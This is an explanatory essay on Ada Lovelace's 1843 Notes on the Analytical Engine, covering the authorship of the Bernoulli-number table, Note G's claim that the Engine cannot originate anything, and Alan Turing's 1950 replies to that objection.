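# Ada Lovelace's 1843 Notes, Note G and Turing's reply to "Lady Lovelace's Objection"

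## What did Ada Lovelace publish in 1843?

In 1843, Ada Lovelace (1815–1852) published seven Notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage (1791–1871) designed but never built. The Notes were appendices to somebody else's article, which she had translated from French, and they remained her only scientific publication. They contain the words behind the argument that a computer can do only what people instruct it to do, and so can never originate anything. The British mathematician Alan Turing named this argument "Lady Lovelace's Objection" in 1950 and tried to answer it. The Notes were more important than most appendices because Babbage never wrote a full description of any of his machines. His son, Henry Babbage, reports in *Babbage's Calculating Engines* (1889) that his father thought the article and the Notes together dealt completely with the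 mathematical side.

### Two engines

Lovelace (1843), in *Notes by the Translator*, complained that most people who had heard of Babbage's inventions had only a "misty notion" of them and confused two different machines. The earlier one, the Difference Engine, can only tabulate functions by repeated addition. Luigi Menabrea (1842), in *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, the article that Lovelace translated, explains the principle with the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. Subtracting each from the next gives 3, 5, 7, 9, and subtracting each of those from the next always gives 2. A machine that starts with 9, 5 and 2 on three dials can therefore add 2 to 5 to get 7, then add 7 to 9 to get 16, the next square. Another round gives 9 and then 25. The same method works for any polynomial, given enough dials. The Difference Engine had seven columns, and Lovelace summarized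 everything it could do as six additions in a row. A person also had to calculate the starting values first.

The Analytical Engine was designed to add, subtract, multiply and divide directly, in whatever order its user chose. Its store would be a bank of columns, each holding one number on a stack of discs numbered 0 to 9. Lovelace expected at least two hundred columns, while Babbage (1864), in *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher*, wanted a thousand, with fifty digits on each. The mill would do the arithmetic on one pair of numbers at a time.

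Punched cards direct both parts. Babbage took them from the Jacquard loom, in which a card presses against a bundle of rods: a rod that meets a hole stays where it is, and the card pushes the others along and so raises their threads. In the Engine, Operation-cards set the mill to add, subtract, multiply or divide. Variable-cards fix which columns of the store supply the numbers and which column receives the result. (A "Variable", in Lovelace's usage, is a column.)

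Her own small example is the formula *axⁿ*, with *a* = 5, *n* = 7 and *x* = 98. The attendant puts these three numbers on columns V₁, V₂ and V₃ and reserves V₄ for the answer. This takes seven multiplications: six to raise 98 to the seventh power, and one to multiply the result by 5. All the Operation-cards do is put the mill into its multiplying state seven times. The Variable-cards supply the numbers. For the first multiplication they supply 98 as both factors, giving 9,604. For the second they supply 9,604 and 98, giving 941,192. For the last they bring in the 5 from V₁, and 434,062,766,623,360 appears on V₄.

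The same cards also work for other values of *a* and *x* on the columns. Menabrea extends this to *n* with a counter that starts at *n* − 1 and drops by one at each multiplication. When the counter reaches zero, the Engine moves on, so a single multiplication card serves for any power. Lovelace most wanted her readers to notice this separation of the operations from the numbers they act on.

### From Turin to *Scientific Memoirs*

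In 1840 Babbage took his models and drawings to a scientific meeting in Turin and spent several mornings explaining the Engine to a group of Italian mathematicians and engineers. One of them, Ottaviano Mossotti, was ready to believe that a machine could do arithmetic and even algebra, but he could not see how it would choose between two courses when the right one depended on a result not yet known. Babbage answered that the Engine could choose mechanically when repeated subtraction took a number below zero. Subtracting 511 from 423, for example, fills the higher places of the column with nines, and the carry out of the top place moves an arm. That arm can switch the machine to a different set of cards or wind the current set back to be used again.

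Menabrea, then a young military engineer and later prime minister of Italy, wrote up the talks and published the article in French in the *Bibliothèque Universelle de Genève* in October 1842. He divides mathematical work into a mechanical part, which follows fixed laws, and a part that needs reasoning, and he assigns only the first to the Engine. He writes that the machine is "not a thinking being, but simply an automaton". He published this before Lovelace had written anything on the subject, and her most famous Note is attached by a numbered reference to a similar sentence near the end of his article.

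Lovelace made her translation over the following winter, with the encouragement of Charles Wheatstone, one of the inventors of the electric telegraph. Where Menabrea says that the Engine must exclude all trial and guesswork, she warns in a footnote against taking this too literally, since the machine can discover by trial which of several contingencies has occurred. In another footnote, she denies that the Analytical Engine grew out of the Difference Engine, but Babbage later said that the layout of the Difference Engine had led him to a "vague glimpse" of the Analytical Engine.

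The translation and Notes came out in late August 1843 in volume 3 of Richard Taylor's *Scientific Memoirs*, on pages 666 to 731. The translation of Menabrea's article fills 25 pages and Lovelace's Notes fill 41. She left the translation anonymous and signed the Notes "A. A. L.", for Augusta Ada Lovelace. She had told Babbage in July that she did not want to proclaim who the author was, but wanted readers to be able to connect the work with anything else A. A. L. might write. Many later accounts date the Notes to 1842, probably because the heading of the English text keeps the French article's source line, "No. 82. October 1842".

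### The seven Notes

Note A compares the two Engines and argues that a machine which handles operations separately from numbers might one day act on other material, such as music. Note B describes the store and the cards and works through *axⁿ*. Note C briefly explains "backing", or turning back the prism that carries the cards so that the same cards can act again.

Note D takes Menabrea's main example, a pair of linear equations in two unknowns, and traces every column through all eleven operations. Six of these are multiplications, three are subtractions and two are divisions. Each kind can run as a block, so three Operation-cards are enough. Lovelace also adds a small index to each column's name and raises it whenever the column takes a new value. Note E defines a "cycle" as any group of operations that repeats, and allows for cycles inside cycles. In the same note, Lovelace rejects the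 idea that a machine with numerical output must be doing only arithmetic, and insists that the Engine can combine its quantities exactly as if they were letters.

Note F shows how many cards repetition saves, using the example of eliminating nine unknowns from ten linear equations in ten unknowns. To remove one unknown from a pair of equations, the Engine performs a round of two multiplications and a subtraction for each of the ten terms that remain. There are nine neighbouring pairs, so the first unknown takes 9 × 10 = 90 rounds. The next takes 8 × 9 = 72, and so on down to 1 × 2, for a total of 330. Because the rounds are all alike, Lovelace concludes that three Operation-cards can replace 330. (Each round contains three operations, so by her own notation she could have claimed 990.) She then gives astronomy as a use for such a machine. Astronomers had computed about 295 coefficients for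 the irregularities of the moon's motion, and when she compared their published results, fourteen differed even in sign. Of the rest, only 101 agreed exactly.

Note G, the last, contains the remark about originating. It also has a large table showing, operation by operation, how the Engine would compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions in which each is calculated from those before it. Popular accounts call this table the "first computer program", and most of the argument over who wrote the Notes is about it.

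### Who wrote them?

Babbage gave his account of how the Notes were written in 1864, twelve years after Lovelace's death. When he heard about her translation, he asked why she had not written an original paper, and then suggested that she add some notes. He says that they discussed possible illustrations but she alone chose them. She also did the algebra, except for the Bernoulli numbers, which he had offered to work out to save her the trouble. He recalls that she sent his working back, "having detected a grave mistake".

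Letters from the summer of 1843 show that Lovelace and Babbage posted drafts back and forth between London and her house in Surrey, sometimes more than once a day. On 30 June Babbage approved Note D with one trifling change. On 2 July he corrected what he took to be her mistake about the Variable-cards, and she replied that she had never made it. Two days later she wrote that "you and I between us have made a mess of it". They had miscounted the Variable-cards for the repeated part of the Bernoulli calculation, and she enclosed new lines to replace the wrong ones. By August she was begging him to leave her corrections alone, because his insertions had muddled the sense in one or two places.

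The request that started the Bernoulli table also survives. In the *Letter from Ada Lovelace to Charles Babbage, 10 July 1843*, she wants to include the Bernoulli numbers as an example of something the Engine could work out before any person had done so, and she asks him for "the necessary data & formulae". This reads like a first proposal, but the letter about the miscounted cards, dated 4 July, was written as if the table already existed, so one of the two dates is probably wrong. *Analysing Ada, continued* (Freiberger, 2015) quotes another letter, in which Lovelace has got into a "quagmire and botheration" with the numbers and is going out riding instead.

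This fits Babbage's account fairly well. He supplied formulas, and she worked on the columns, cards and indices and argued with him about them. But some historians have doubted that she could have done even this. Dorothy Stein's *Ada* (1985), a biography that closely examines the mathematical papers, treats Babbage's story as part of a legend and judges that Lovelace never properly grasped the subject. The historian of computing Allan Bromley went further in 1990, writing that she lacked the knowledge to prepare a program for the Engine.

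Stein's case rests on three pieces of evidence, and *An Enchantress of Number?*, a 2024 reassessment in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, rebuts all three. The first is that in 1835, at nineteen, Lovelace could not derive the formula for the sine of a difference from the formula for the sine of a sum. A modern student would substitute a negative angle, but her textbook, which dated from 1800, proved such formulas by drawing triangles and never mentioned negative angles. The second is a misprint in Menabrea's French, *cos* (cosine) for *cas* (case), which she translated literally into a phrase that makes no sense. This was careless, but Babbage and Wheatstone missed it too, and no edition corrected it until 1953.

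The third piece of evidence looked by far the most damaging. In letters to her tutor, the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, Lovelace fails at an elementary exercise, checking that a given function satisfies an equation. Stein dated these letters to November 1842, just before the translation. Lovelace had written the day and month but no year, and somebody later pencilled "1842" on one of them. De Morgan's reply is dated 14 November 1840. So she failed the exercise in her first months of study with him, and a year later she was working on second-order differential equations. This is strong evidence that by 1843 she could write and understand the mathematics in the Notes but, as *An Enchantress of Number?* also says, it does not prove that she wrote it alone.

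The claim that Lovelace was the "first programmer" is a separate, weaker one. According to Rojas (2023), *The first computer program*, Babbage sketched 26 programming examples between 1836 and 1841. The one he numbered first is dated 4 August 1837, six years before the Notes came out. It solves a pair of linear equations in a table that lists each operation and the contents of each column. Misa (2022), in *Comment on: "Was Ada Lovelace Actually the First Programmer?"*, agrees that the title "first programmer" is an anachronism, but holds that the archives point to Lovelace as the author of the step-by-step procedure for the Bernoulli numbers.

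That seems the most probable reading, though the letters cannot prove it. Babbage had mentioned the Bernoulli numbers as a task for the Engine in a letter of about January 1841, so the idea may not have been new to either of them. His 1864 account covers the algebra but not who broke it down into operations. The two also met in London to go over the drafts, and he could have contributed much there that was never written down.

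Authorship is easier to assign for the general passages about what the Engine is and what it can do. In Note A, Lovelace describes the Engine as a machine for operations in general and says she does not know whether its inventor ever shared this view. When Babbage returned that Note to her in July, he called it "admirable and philosophic" and asked her not to alter it. On 28 July she wrote to him that the table in Note G and everything before it in that Note had gone missing, at his house or at the printer's. That part of the Note includes the remark about originating. She supposed she would have to write something better in its place, since she could not recall exactly what she had said.

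## What does Note G say the Engine can and cannot do?

Note G begins by warning against "exaggerated ideas" about the Engine. Lovelace observes that people tend to overrate anything new and remarkable, then undervalue it when they discover that they expected too much. Her remark about originating comes directly after this, so she wrote it with both mistakes in mind.

### The opening paragraph

Lovelace writes that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", but she never defines "originate". A pretension is a claim, so she is mainly telling readers what they should not claim for the machine. She is also writing only about the Engine, whose design she knew well, and not about all possible machines.

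She then writes that the Engine "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform", meaning that it can carry out any procedure a person can spell out. She does not write "only". The physicist Douglas Hartree added that word in 1946, when he wrote that computers "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do", a remark that *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) quotes. Hartree's wording rules out the machine doing things that nobody ordered, a possibility that Lovelace's sentence leaves open. But we should not read too much into the missing word, because the sentences around hers set other limits on the Engine.

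One of those limits is that the Engine can follow analysis, but "has no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths". Analysis here means algebra and calculus. To follow it is to work out what mathematicians' existing rules imply, and to anticipate a truth would be to reach it before anybody had supplied it. Lovelace concludes that the Engine's job is to help in "making available what we are already acquainted with". *Reading Note G*, an article in *Digital Humanities Quarterly*, says people often omit this sentence when quoting the passage, and complains that doing so overlooks the labour the machine does. The complaint is fair, since "making available" could cover a calculation that no person would live long enough to finish.

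Lovelace then turns to an indirect effect on science. To put a formula on cards, somebody has to take it apart and rearrange it, and she expects this work to show mathematicians things about the formula that they had missed. The Engine would thus lead to new ideas, but they would occur to the people who prepare its work. She admits that this is "somewhat speculative". Note E seems to contain a small example. She uses the summation sign Σ there for a repeated group of operations, and notices that on the Engine the sign would stand for a physical event, the prism turning back to present the same cards again.

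Lovelace is less certain than her famous sentence suggests about whether the Engine could follow analysis "in its whole extent." She says only building and using one would satisfy everybody. By her account, it can do arithmetic and algebra, handle numbers of any size, replace one formula with another, and change course when a specified event occurs.

Calculus is harder for the Engine. A translator's footnote in *Sketch of The Analytical Engine* explains that the machine can represent only finite steps, so any calculation that directly needs a quantity to grow or shrink without end is "absolutely beyond the sphere of its powers". People must work around this by giving the Engine the steps for calculating a limit or, if they already know the answer's form, telling it to compute that form directly. To differentiate *axⁿ*, for example, they can tell it to compute *anxⁿ⁻¹*.

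### The Bernoulli numbers as an order

The calculation at the end of Note G, for which Babbage supplied the algebra and Lovelace most probably the steps, shows how much an order has to contain. The Bernoulli numbers appear as coefficients when *x*/(*eˣ* − 1) is written out in powers of *x*:

*x*/(*eˣ* − 1) = 1 − *x*/2 + B₁*x*²/2 + B₃*x*⁴/(2·3·4) + B₅*x*⁶/(2·3·4·5·6) + …

Lovelace gives them odd numbers. Her B₁, B₃, B₅ and B₇ are the B₂, B₄, B₆ and B₈ of modern textbooks.

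The upside-down fraction, (*eˣ* − 1)/*x*, has a series that contains no unknowns: 1 + *x*/2 + *x*²/(2·3) + … If we multiply the two series together, the result has to be exactly 1, so the coefficient of every power of *x* must come to zero. Lovelace takes the coefficient of *x*²ⁿ, multiplies it by 2·3·…·2*n*, and gets the formula that the Engine is to use:

0 = −½·(2*n*−1)/(2*n*+1) + B₁·(2*n*/2) + B₃·(2*n*(2*n*−1)(2*n*−2))/(2·3·4) + … + B₂ₙ₋₁

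Each increase in *n* adds one new Bernoulli number to the formula, as the last term and with a coefficient of 1. With *n* = 1 the formula is 0 = −1/6 + B₁, so B₁ = 1/6. With *n* = 2 it is 0 = −3/10 + 2B₁ + B₃. Substituting 1/6 for B₁ gives 0 = 1/30 + B₃, so B₃ = −1/30. In the same way, *n* = 3 gives B₅ = 1/42. Lovelace knew simpler methods and says that she chose this one to illustrate the Engine's powers.

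Lovelace's printed table covers *n* = 4. At the start, V₁ holds 1, V₂ holds 2 and V₃ holds *n*. V₂₁, V₂₂ and V₂₃ hold the three Bernoulli numbers already found, and V₂₄ is reserved for B₇. She gives the results as expressions such as 2*n* − 1. Here are her 25 operations with the numbers filled in and two faulty lines corrected.

| Operation | Calculation | Result goes to | Value | Value on repetition |
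|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V₂ × V₃ | V₄, V₅, V₆ | 8 | |
| 2 | V₄ − V₁ | V₄ | 7 | |
| 3 | V₅ + V₁ | V₅ | 9 | |
| 4 | V₄ ÷ V₅ (printed as V₅ ÷ V₄) | V₁₁ | 7/9 | |
| 5 | V₁₁ ÷ V₂ | V₁₁ | 7/18 | |
| 6 | V₁₃ − V₁₁ | V₁₃ | −7/18 | |
| 7 | V₃ − V₁ | V₁₀ | 3 | |
| 8 | V₂ + V₇ | V₇ | 2 | |
| 9 | V₆ ÷ V₇ | V₁₁ | 4 | |
| 10 | V₂₁ × V₁₁ | V₁₂ | 2/3 | |
| 11 | V₁₂ + V₁₃ | V₁₃ | 5/18 | |
| 12 | V₁₀ − V₁ | V₁₀ | 2 | |
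| 13 | V₆ − V₁ | V₆ | 7 | 5 |
| 14 | V₁ + V₇ | V₇ | 3 | 5 |
| 15 | V₆ ÷ V₇ | V₈ | 7/3 | 1 |
| 16 | V₈ × V₁₁ | V₁₁ | 28/3 | 14 |
| 17 | V₆ − V₁ | V₆ | 6 | 4 |
| 18 | V₁ + V₇ | V₇ | 4 | 6 |
| 19 | V₆ ÷ V₇ | V₉ | 3/2 | 2/3 |
| 20 | V₉ × V₁₁ | V₁₁ | 14 | 28/3 |
| 21 | V₂₂ × V₁₁ (V₂₃ on repetition) | V₁₂ | −7/15 | 2/9 |
| 22 | V₁₂ + V₁₃ | V₁₃ | −17/90 | 1/30 |
| 23 | V₁₀ − V₁ | V₁₀ | 1 | 0 |
| 24 | V₂₄ − V₁₃ (printed as V₁₃ + V₂₄) | V₂₄ | −1/30 | |
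| 25 | V₁ + V₃ | V₃ | 5 | |

Column V₁₃ keeps the running total. Operations 1 to 6 put the first term of the formula on it, operations 8 to 11 add the term with B₁, and operations 13 to 22 add the term with B₃. B₁ is multiplied by 8/2 = 4, and B₃ is multiplied by that same 4 and by two more fractions, 7/3 and 6/4. The Engine makes each new fraction by subtracting 1 from the numerator, on V₆, and adding 1 to the denominator, on V₇. The same steps produce the two further fractions for B₅, 5/5 and 4/6, so operations 13 to 23 can repeat without new Operation-cards.

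Operation 7 subtracts 1 from *n* to test whether the Engine has what it needs for the current number. The formula doesn't use the result, and Lovelace says the operation will be "unintelligible" to anyone who forgets that the Engine is supposed to be computing the whole sequence from the beginning. If *n* is 1, the subtraction leaves zero on V₁₀, so the Engine stores B₁ and either stops or increases *n* to 2 and starts again. If anything is left on V₁₀, it continues to operation 8. Operations 12 and 23 repeat the test, each subtracting another 1. For *n* = 4, V₁₀ reads 3, 2, 1 and finally 0, which ends the calculation. Menabrea had already described a similar test, in which the mill subtracts one exponent from another and calls for different cards if nothing remains. The machine does choose between two courses in these tests, but a person has set out both in advance.

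As in Note F, repetition reduces the number of cards needed. B₁ takes nine operations, B₃ fourteen and B₅ twenty-five, and each later number takes eleven more than the one before it. B₇ therefore takes thirty-six, but twenty-five Operation-cards and about seventy-five Variable-cards are enough for every number in the sequence, because both kinds of card can repeat. Misa describes the structure as two nested loops, with operations 13 to 23 repeating inside each calculation and the whole calculation repeating for each new number. Lovelace says in a footnote that the Engine could compute millions of Bernoulli numbers with no change except the regular addition of 1 to *n*.

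### How complete was the order?

Several modern readers hesitate to call the table a program. A writer in Scientific American calls it the first published computer program, but reports that some historians consider it technically an "execution trace", a record of the operations in one run. Freiberger also uses the word "trace", and quotes the historian Doron Swade, who describes the table as having "algorithmic intention". The University of Oxford's *Ada Lovelace* (2020), a web page that rewrites the calculation in the programming language Julia, notes that Lovelace did not describe the conditions for repeating operations 13 to 23. This is true of the table, which only has a line announcing the repetition, but in the text of the Note she explains that V₁₀ determines which course to follow by "feeling for the value of *n*".

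A more serious problem on the same page is how the results would get to the right columns. Operation 21 has to take its Bernoulli number from V₂₂, then from V₂₃, and so on along the row, and operation 24 has to deliver each new result one column further on. Lovelace says that the Variable-cards can easily provide for this, since the change is always the same, but she does not show how. In a talk published by the University of Oxford (2015), the speaker calls the table a scheme for a sequence of programs, each of which produces the next Bernoulli number. That describes what she printed rather well, but she claimed more for the table, and her claim depends on the card arrangement she left out.

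The table also contains a mistake in operation 4. When the operation begins, V₄ holds 2*n* − 1 and V₅ holds 2*n* + 1. The printed instruction divides V₅ by V₄, which for *n* = 4 gives 9/7. But the results column of the same line has (2*n* − 1)/(2*n* + 1), or 7/9, which is what the formula needs. The instruction therefore has V₄ and V₅ in the wrong order. An Engine following it would start its total at −9/14 instead of −7/18, and end with −139/630 on V₁₃ instead of 1/30. Since the stated result is correct, the mistake is more likely a copying or printing error than a misunderstanding of the mathematics.

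Operation 24 is a less clear case. The total on V₁₃ is 1/30, and B₇ has to cancel it, so B₇ is −1/30. The printed instruction adds the total to an empty column and gets +1/30. Lovelace says she is leaving the signs of the Bernoulli numbers out of the table and that the Engine would produce them correctly. That is a reasonable excuse for a single number, but if the Engine used the printed instruction from the beginning, it would get −1/6 for B₁ and then use that wrong value to get −19/30 for B₃, even with operation 4 corrected.

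Lovelace had conceded in Note A that such errors could occur, since however reliable the mechanism is, "the cards may give it wrong orders". If the cards had specified 9 divided by 7 instead of 7 divided by 9, the Engine would have carried out that division. A mathematician who saw 9/7 beside the formula would suspect a mistake, but the Engine could not detect one unless somebody had also put a check on the cards.

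### New results from given rules

Menabrea had described the Engine's limits in terms of thinking. He calls it "not a thinking being" when he explains why it cannot guess its way through a division, and repeats the remark about an expression whose value approaches π as *n* grows. The Engine could compute this expression for any finite *n*, but Menabrea says it could not be expected to recognize π in the results, because that would require interpreting them. A card could supply π if somebody had foreseen the case. Lovelace attached Note G to his later statement that the machine is not "the being that reflects" but carries out what an intelligent being has conceived.

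*Reading Note G* takes Lovelace's passage as a restatement of Menabrea's view. The two agree about who supplies the ideas, but Lovelace's paragraph is narrower, since it deals with orders and mathematical truths and never mentions thought. Menabrea also qualifies his view, placing interpretation beyond the machine unless someone can express the interpretation itself in the machine's own symbols.

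Elsewhere in the Notes, Lovelace seems to promise much more. In Note A she writes that if the relations between musical sounds could be expressed as operations of the kind it performs, the Engine "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music". In Note F she imagines people inventing mathematical laws arbitrarily and setting the Engine to work on them, which would give "numerical results which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining". She expected little practical use from this and called it "a kind of philosophical amusement". Both examples seem to conflict with her claim in Note G that the Engine originates nothing.

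The passages are consistent if Lovelace means that people have to supply the rules but the results may be new to everybody. Note F supports this reading, because she says there that the Engine can solve a formula nobody has worked out before, as long as we know "the series of operations to be gone through". To "know how to order" a calculation is therefore to know its steps, which a person can do without knowing the answer. In the Bernoulli table, the formula and the 25 operations come from people, but the Engine could run on to numbers that no person had calculated. Lovelace told Babbage that she wanted the example for this reason.

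The sentence about "what we are already acquainted with" fits least well. Taken literally, it would limit the Engine to returning known facts, and the calculation Lovelace prints a few pages later would have no purpose. The sentence makes better sense if the phrase refers to the laws of mathematics and not to every number that follows from them. In Note A, she similarly describes the Engine's powers as "co-extensive with our knowledge of the laws of analysis". This limit can move, because mathematicians can put each new law they discover on the cards.

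On this reading, the Engine could easily surprise its users without originating anything. A University of Birmingham commentary draws the same distinction and criticizes Turing for treating surprise and origination as the same thing.

The music example is the hardest to reconcile with Lovelace's claim that the Engine cannot originate anything, because the rules of harmony exclude some notes but leave the composer to choose among the rest. A machine that composes needs some way to make that choice, and Lovelace does not say where it would come from. If a person put a rule for choosing on the punched cards, the Engine would be following orders, as it does with the Bernoulli numbers, although the person might have no idea what the piece would sound like.

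## How did her sentence become an objection, and how did Turing answer it in 1950?

Lovelace's sentence became part of the argument over thinking machines in 1949, three years after the argument began. In the autumn of 1946 newspapers were calling the new computers "electronic brains". On 4 November the New Zealand newspaper *Press* (1946) quoted Admiral Mountbatten on a "revolution of the mind" and mentioned a machine that could play chess. Three days later Hartree, who had just become a professor at Cambridge, protested in a letter to *The Times*, which is the source of his remark that computers can "only" follow instructions.

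On the same day, the *Daily Telegraph* printed interviews with Hartree and Turing, who was designing a computer called the ACE at the National Physical Laboratory near London. Gonçalves's *Can machines think?* reconstructs the dispute starting from these interviews. Turing expected that people would question the machine as easily as they question one another, perhaps in thirty years. Hartree said that the operator would always have to do a great deal of thinking, and that the fashion for decrying human reason "leads straight to Nazism".

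Turing replied in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947. He granted Hartree's premise that a machine would have made a mistake if it did something other than what it was instructed to do. But he pointed out that people had so far given computers only jobs they had already thought out in detail, and he asked whether this was always necessary. He wanted "a machine that can learn from experience", and proposed to get one by letting it alter its own instructions.

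A computer can do this if it stores its instructions as numbers. In an example from Turing's 1950 paper, the instruction 6809430217 makes a machine add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and leave the result in 4302. The final 17 is the code for this kind of addition. If the machine adds 1,000,000 to the instruction itself, the instruction becomes 6810430217, and the next time the machine runs it, it will take the number from position 6810 instead of 6809.

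In 1948 Turing gave a second answer in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report that the philosopher Jack Copeland, editor of *The Essential Turing* (2004), describes as, in effect, the first manifesto of AI. Turing compared crediting a machine's intelligence to its maker with crediting a pupil's discoveries to the teacher. He argued that a good teacher is pleased with the pupil's results but does not claim them.

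Gonçalves argues that Hartree pushed Turing to think about learning in machines. Turing had been writing about machine intelligence since December 1945, but Gonçalves finds no mention of learning in his papers before November 1946, when it appears in a letter to Ross Ashby. Ashby was planning a machine to model the brain, and Turing (1946) advised him to experiment on the ACE "instead of building a special machine". The timing fits Gonçalves's account, but Ashby's interest in the brain could also have prompted the idea, and Turing may have had it earlier without writing it down.

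Hartree repeated his protest in his book *Calculating Instruments and Machines* (1949), adding that he had "found afterwards" that Lovelace had made the same point a century before. He was therefore quoting her to support a position he already held. He conceded that her remark did not rule out electronic equipment that could "think for itself", or that could acquire a conditioned reflex as a basis for learning. He called whether this was possible "a stimulating and exciting question", but the machines "constructed or projected at the time" did not seem to have the property.

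### What Turing took the objection to be

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game. In its best-known version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing then answered nine objections, the sixth of which is "Lady Lovelace's Objection". His friend Robin Gandy remembered him reading parts of the paper aloud with a giggle and thought he meant it more as propaganda than as philosophy. This may explain why some of the replies are brief.

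Turing slightly misquotes Lovelace, dropping "whatever" from "no pretensions whatever", though Hartree had copied her sentence correctly. He also cites the source as "a memoir by Lady Lovelace (1842)", although the memoir was Menabrea's and her Notes came out in 1843. These errors don't weaken his argument, but his later paraphrases change more. He considers the claims that a machine can "never do anything really new" and can never "take us by surprise", and near the end of the paper he restates the objection as the view that a machine "can only do what we know how to order it to do". This last version combines Lovelace's "know how to order it" with Hartree's "only".

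### The replies

Turing begins by quoting Hartree's concession and says he is "in thorough agreement" with it. He reads Hartree as saying that the evidence available to Lovelace gave her no reason to think the Engine could learn, which leaves open whether it could. He adds that she and Babbage had "no obligation" to "claim all that could be claimed".

That is fair to a writer who was warning readers against exaggerated ideas. But Lovelace knew the Engine's design, and her reason was that a person has to spell out whatever procedure it follows, not that evidence was lacking. Turing also seems to have misread Hartree. He takes "at the time" to mean the 1840s, but Hartree had just described his own protest of 1946, and Gonçalves reads the sentence as a response to Turing's 1947 lecture. If that is right, Hartree was doubting the computers of the 1940s, and the two men agreed less than Turing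 suggests.

#### The Engine was universal

Turing next argues that the Engine may have had the property after all. His argument depends on universality, which he explains using discrete-state machines, machines that jump from one definite state to another. His example is a wheel that clicks through a third of a turn every second unless a lever stops it, and that lights a lamp in one of its three positions. A computer can imitate the wheel by storing the number 1, 2 or 3 to represent its position. Each second, the computer moves to the next number, going from 3 back to 1, unless the lever is on. It reports that the lamp is lit whenever the number is 3.

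The same method works for any discrete-state machine whose table of states we know, provided the computer has enough storage and speed. Turing estimated that the computer at Manchester, where he then worked, had about 2 to the power 165,000 states. If some discrete-state machine can learn to think for itself, the Analytical Engine could imitate it, given a suitable program and enough storage and speed, because the Engine was universal. It would then "in a sense" have that ability too.

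Anyone who accepts Lovelace's objection will reject the supposition, because they deny that any such machine could exist. The argument does show that if a modern digital computer can originate something, a large and fast enough Analytical Engine could have done so too, despite using brass wheels instead of electronics. But Turing needs another argument to show that either of them can.

Universality also doesn't determine which learning machine to imitate. *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test* (2012) points out that one universal machine can carry out any computation, but no learning method is best for every problem. According to the "No Free Lunch" theorems, no learning algorithm is better than any other across all possible problems taken together. This doesn't refute Turing's reply, because the Engine needs to imitate only one successful learner. But somebody has to find that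 learner first, and Turing devotes the last part of his paper to how they might do it.

#### Is human work any more original?

Turing answers the claim that machines never do anything really new by citing the proverb that there is nothing new under the sun. He asks who can be certain that his own "original work" was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching", or the result of following well-known general principles. Earlier in the paper, he suggests that people who think machines can't do anything new are generalizing from the machines they have seen, most of which had very little storage and did one narrow job.

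Turing claims only that the proverb "There is nothing new under the sun" parries the objection "for a moment", which seems about right. If "original" means owing nothing to anyone else, then probably no human work is original, and it would be unfair to demand this of machines. But the objector can choose a weaker standard. A student who has learned general principles still has to work out how to apply them, whereas Lovelace's cards specify every operation. To meet this standard, Turing would need a machine that can be given principles and work out the steps itself.

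#### Surprise

Turing prefers the version about surprise because he can answer it from experience: "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He admits that this is largely his own fault, because he works out what a machine will do in a "hurried, slipshod fashion". He might assume, for instance, that the voltage at one point is the same as at another. By the time he runs the experiment, he has forgotten the assumption, and the result surprises him.

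Critics have found this reply the easiest to attack. *Can 'Digital Computers' Be Surprised by Us?* (2017) calls such surprises trivial, since we expect people to make mistakes in calculation. In an interview with Mind Matters (2020), the logician Selmer Bringsjord said that Turing had addressed the objection only "charitably put". The same page quotes the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s summary of the criticism, which says that computers do things we did not intend because we were careless or not clever enough, or because the hardware failed, and that we would not want to say in any of these cases that the computer had originated something. This seems correct, because if Turing guessed a voltage wrongly, his surprise came from his own error and does not show that the machine originated anything.

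Turing expected his critic to attribute the surprise to "some creative mental act" on Turing's part and give the machine no credit. He gave two answers. The first was that the critic had returned to the argument from consciousness, which Turing had already discussed. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that a machine would not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that if we insist on this kind of proof, we can never know that another person thinks either, and that in practice we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

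His other answer is that being surprised takes as much of a creative mental act whether the cause is "a man, a book, a machine or anything else", so the observer's contribution is no reason to discount machines in particular. But the book is an awkward example for Turing, because when a book surprises its reader, we credit the author. An objector can likewise credit a computer's surprises to its programmer, and the observer's reaction does not help to decide which of them deserves the credit.

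#### Facts and their consequences

Turing thinks people who deny that machines can surprise us are making a mistake common among philosophers and mathematicians. They assume that when a mind learns a fact, all its consequences "spring into the mind simultaneously with it", so they see no value in "the mere working out of consequences". The Bernoulli table is a counterexample. Its formula fixes every number in the sequence, but nobody knows the millionth until a person or machine calculates it.

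This is a better reply than the one about Turing's slipshod calculations, because even a careful person cannot follow every consequence of a program. But it does not answer Lovelace, who never made the mistake he describes. She expected new results from the Engine and still denied that it originated anything, so she could have accepted everything he says here about the value of working out consequences.

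Elsewhere in the paper, Turing gives a more striking example of unpredictability in his reply to the argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. He answers that undiscovered laws may govern our behaviour, and that the laws of even a small machine can be hard to find. He had put a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and, when given a sixteen-figure number, returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the results to predict the output for an untried number. Trying all the numbers, at two seconds each, would take hundreds of millions of years.

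The program shows that a machine can follow fixed instructions exactly and still baffle anyone who sees only its answers. It does not baffle someone who has the instructions, since Turing could have worked out any reply by hand. Lovelace's remark is about the people who give the orders, so a program that baffles only outsiders does not weaken it.

### Teaching a machine

Turing returns to Lovelace in the seventh and last section of the paper, "Learning Machines", after admitting that he has "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". He restates her objection as saying that a machine can do only what we tell it to. On this view, a machine given an idea responds and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer.

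He then compares a mind to an atomic pile, an early form of nuclear reactor. When a neutron enters a pile below the critical size, it causes a disturbance that dies away. In a larger pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing suggests that most human minds are "subcritical", producing on average less than one new idea for each idea they receive. If each idea led on average to half an idea, the total, including the first idea, would be 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. A few minds are "supercritical", in which one idea may grow into a whole theory. Turing asks whether a machine could be supercritical too.

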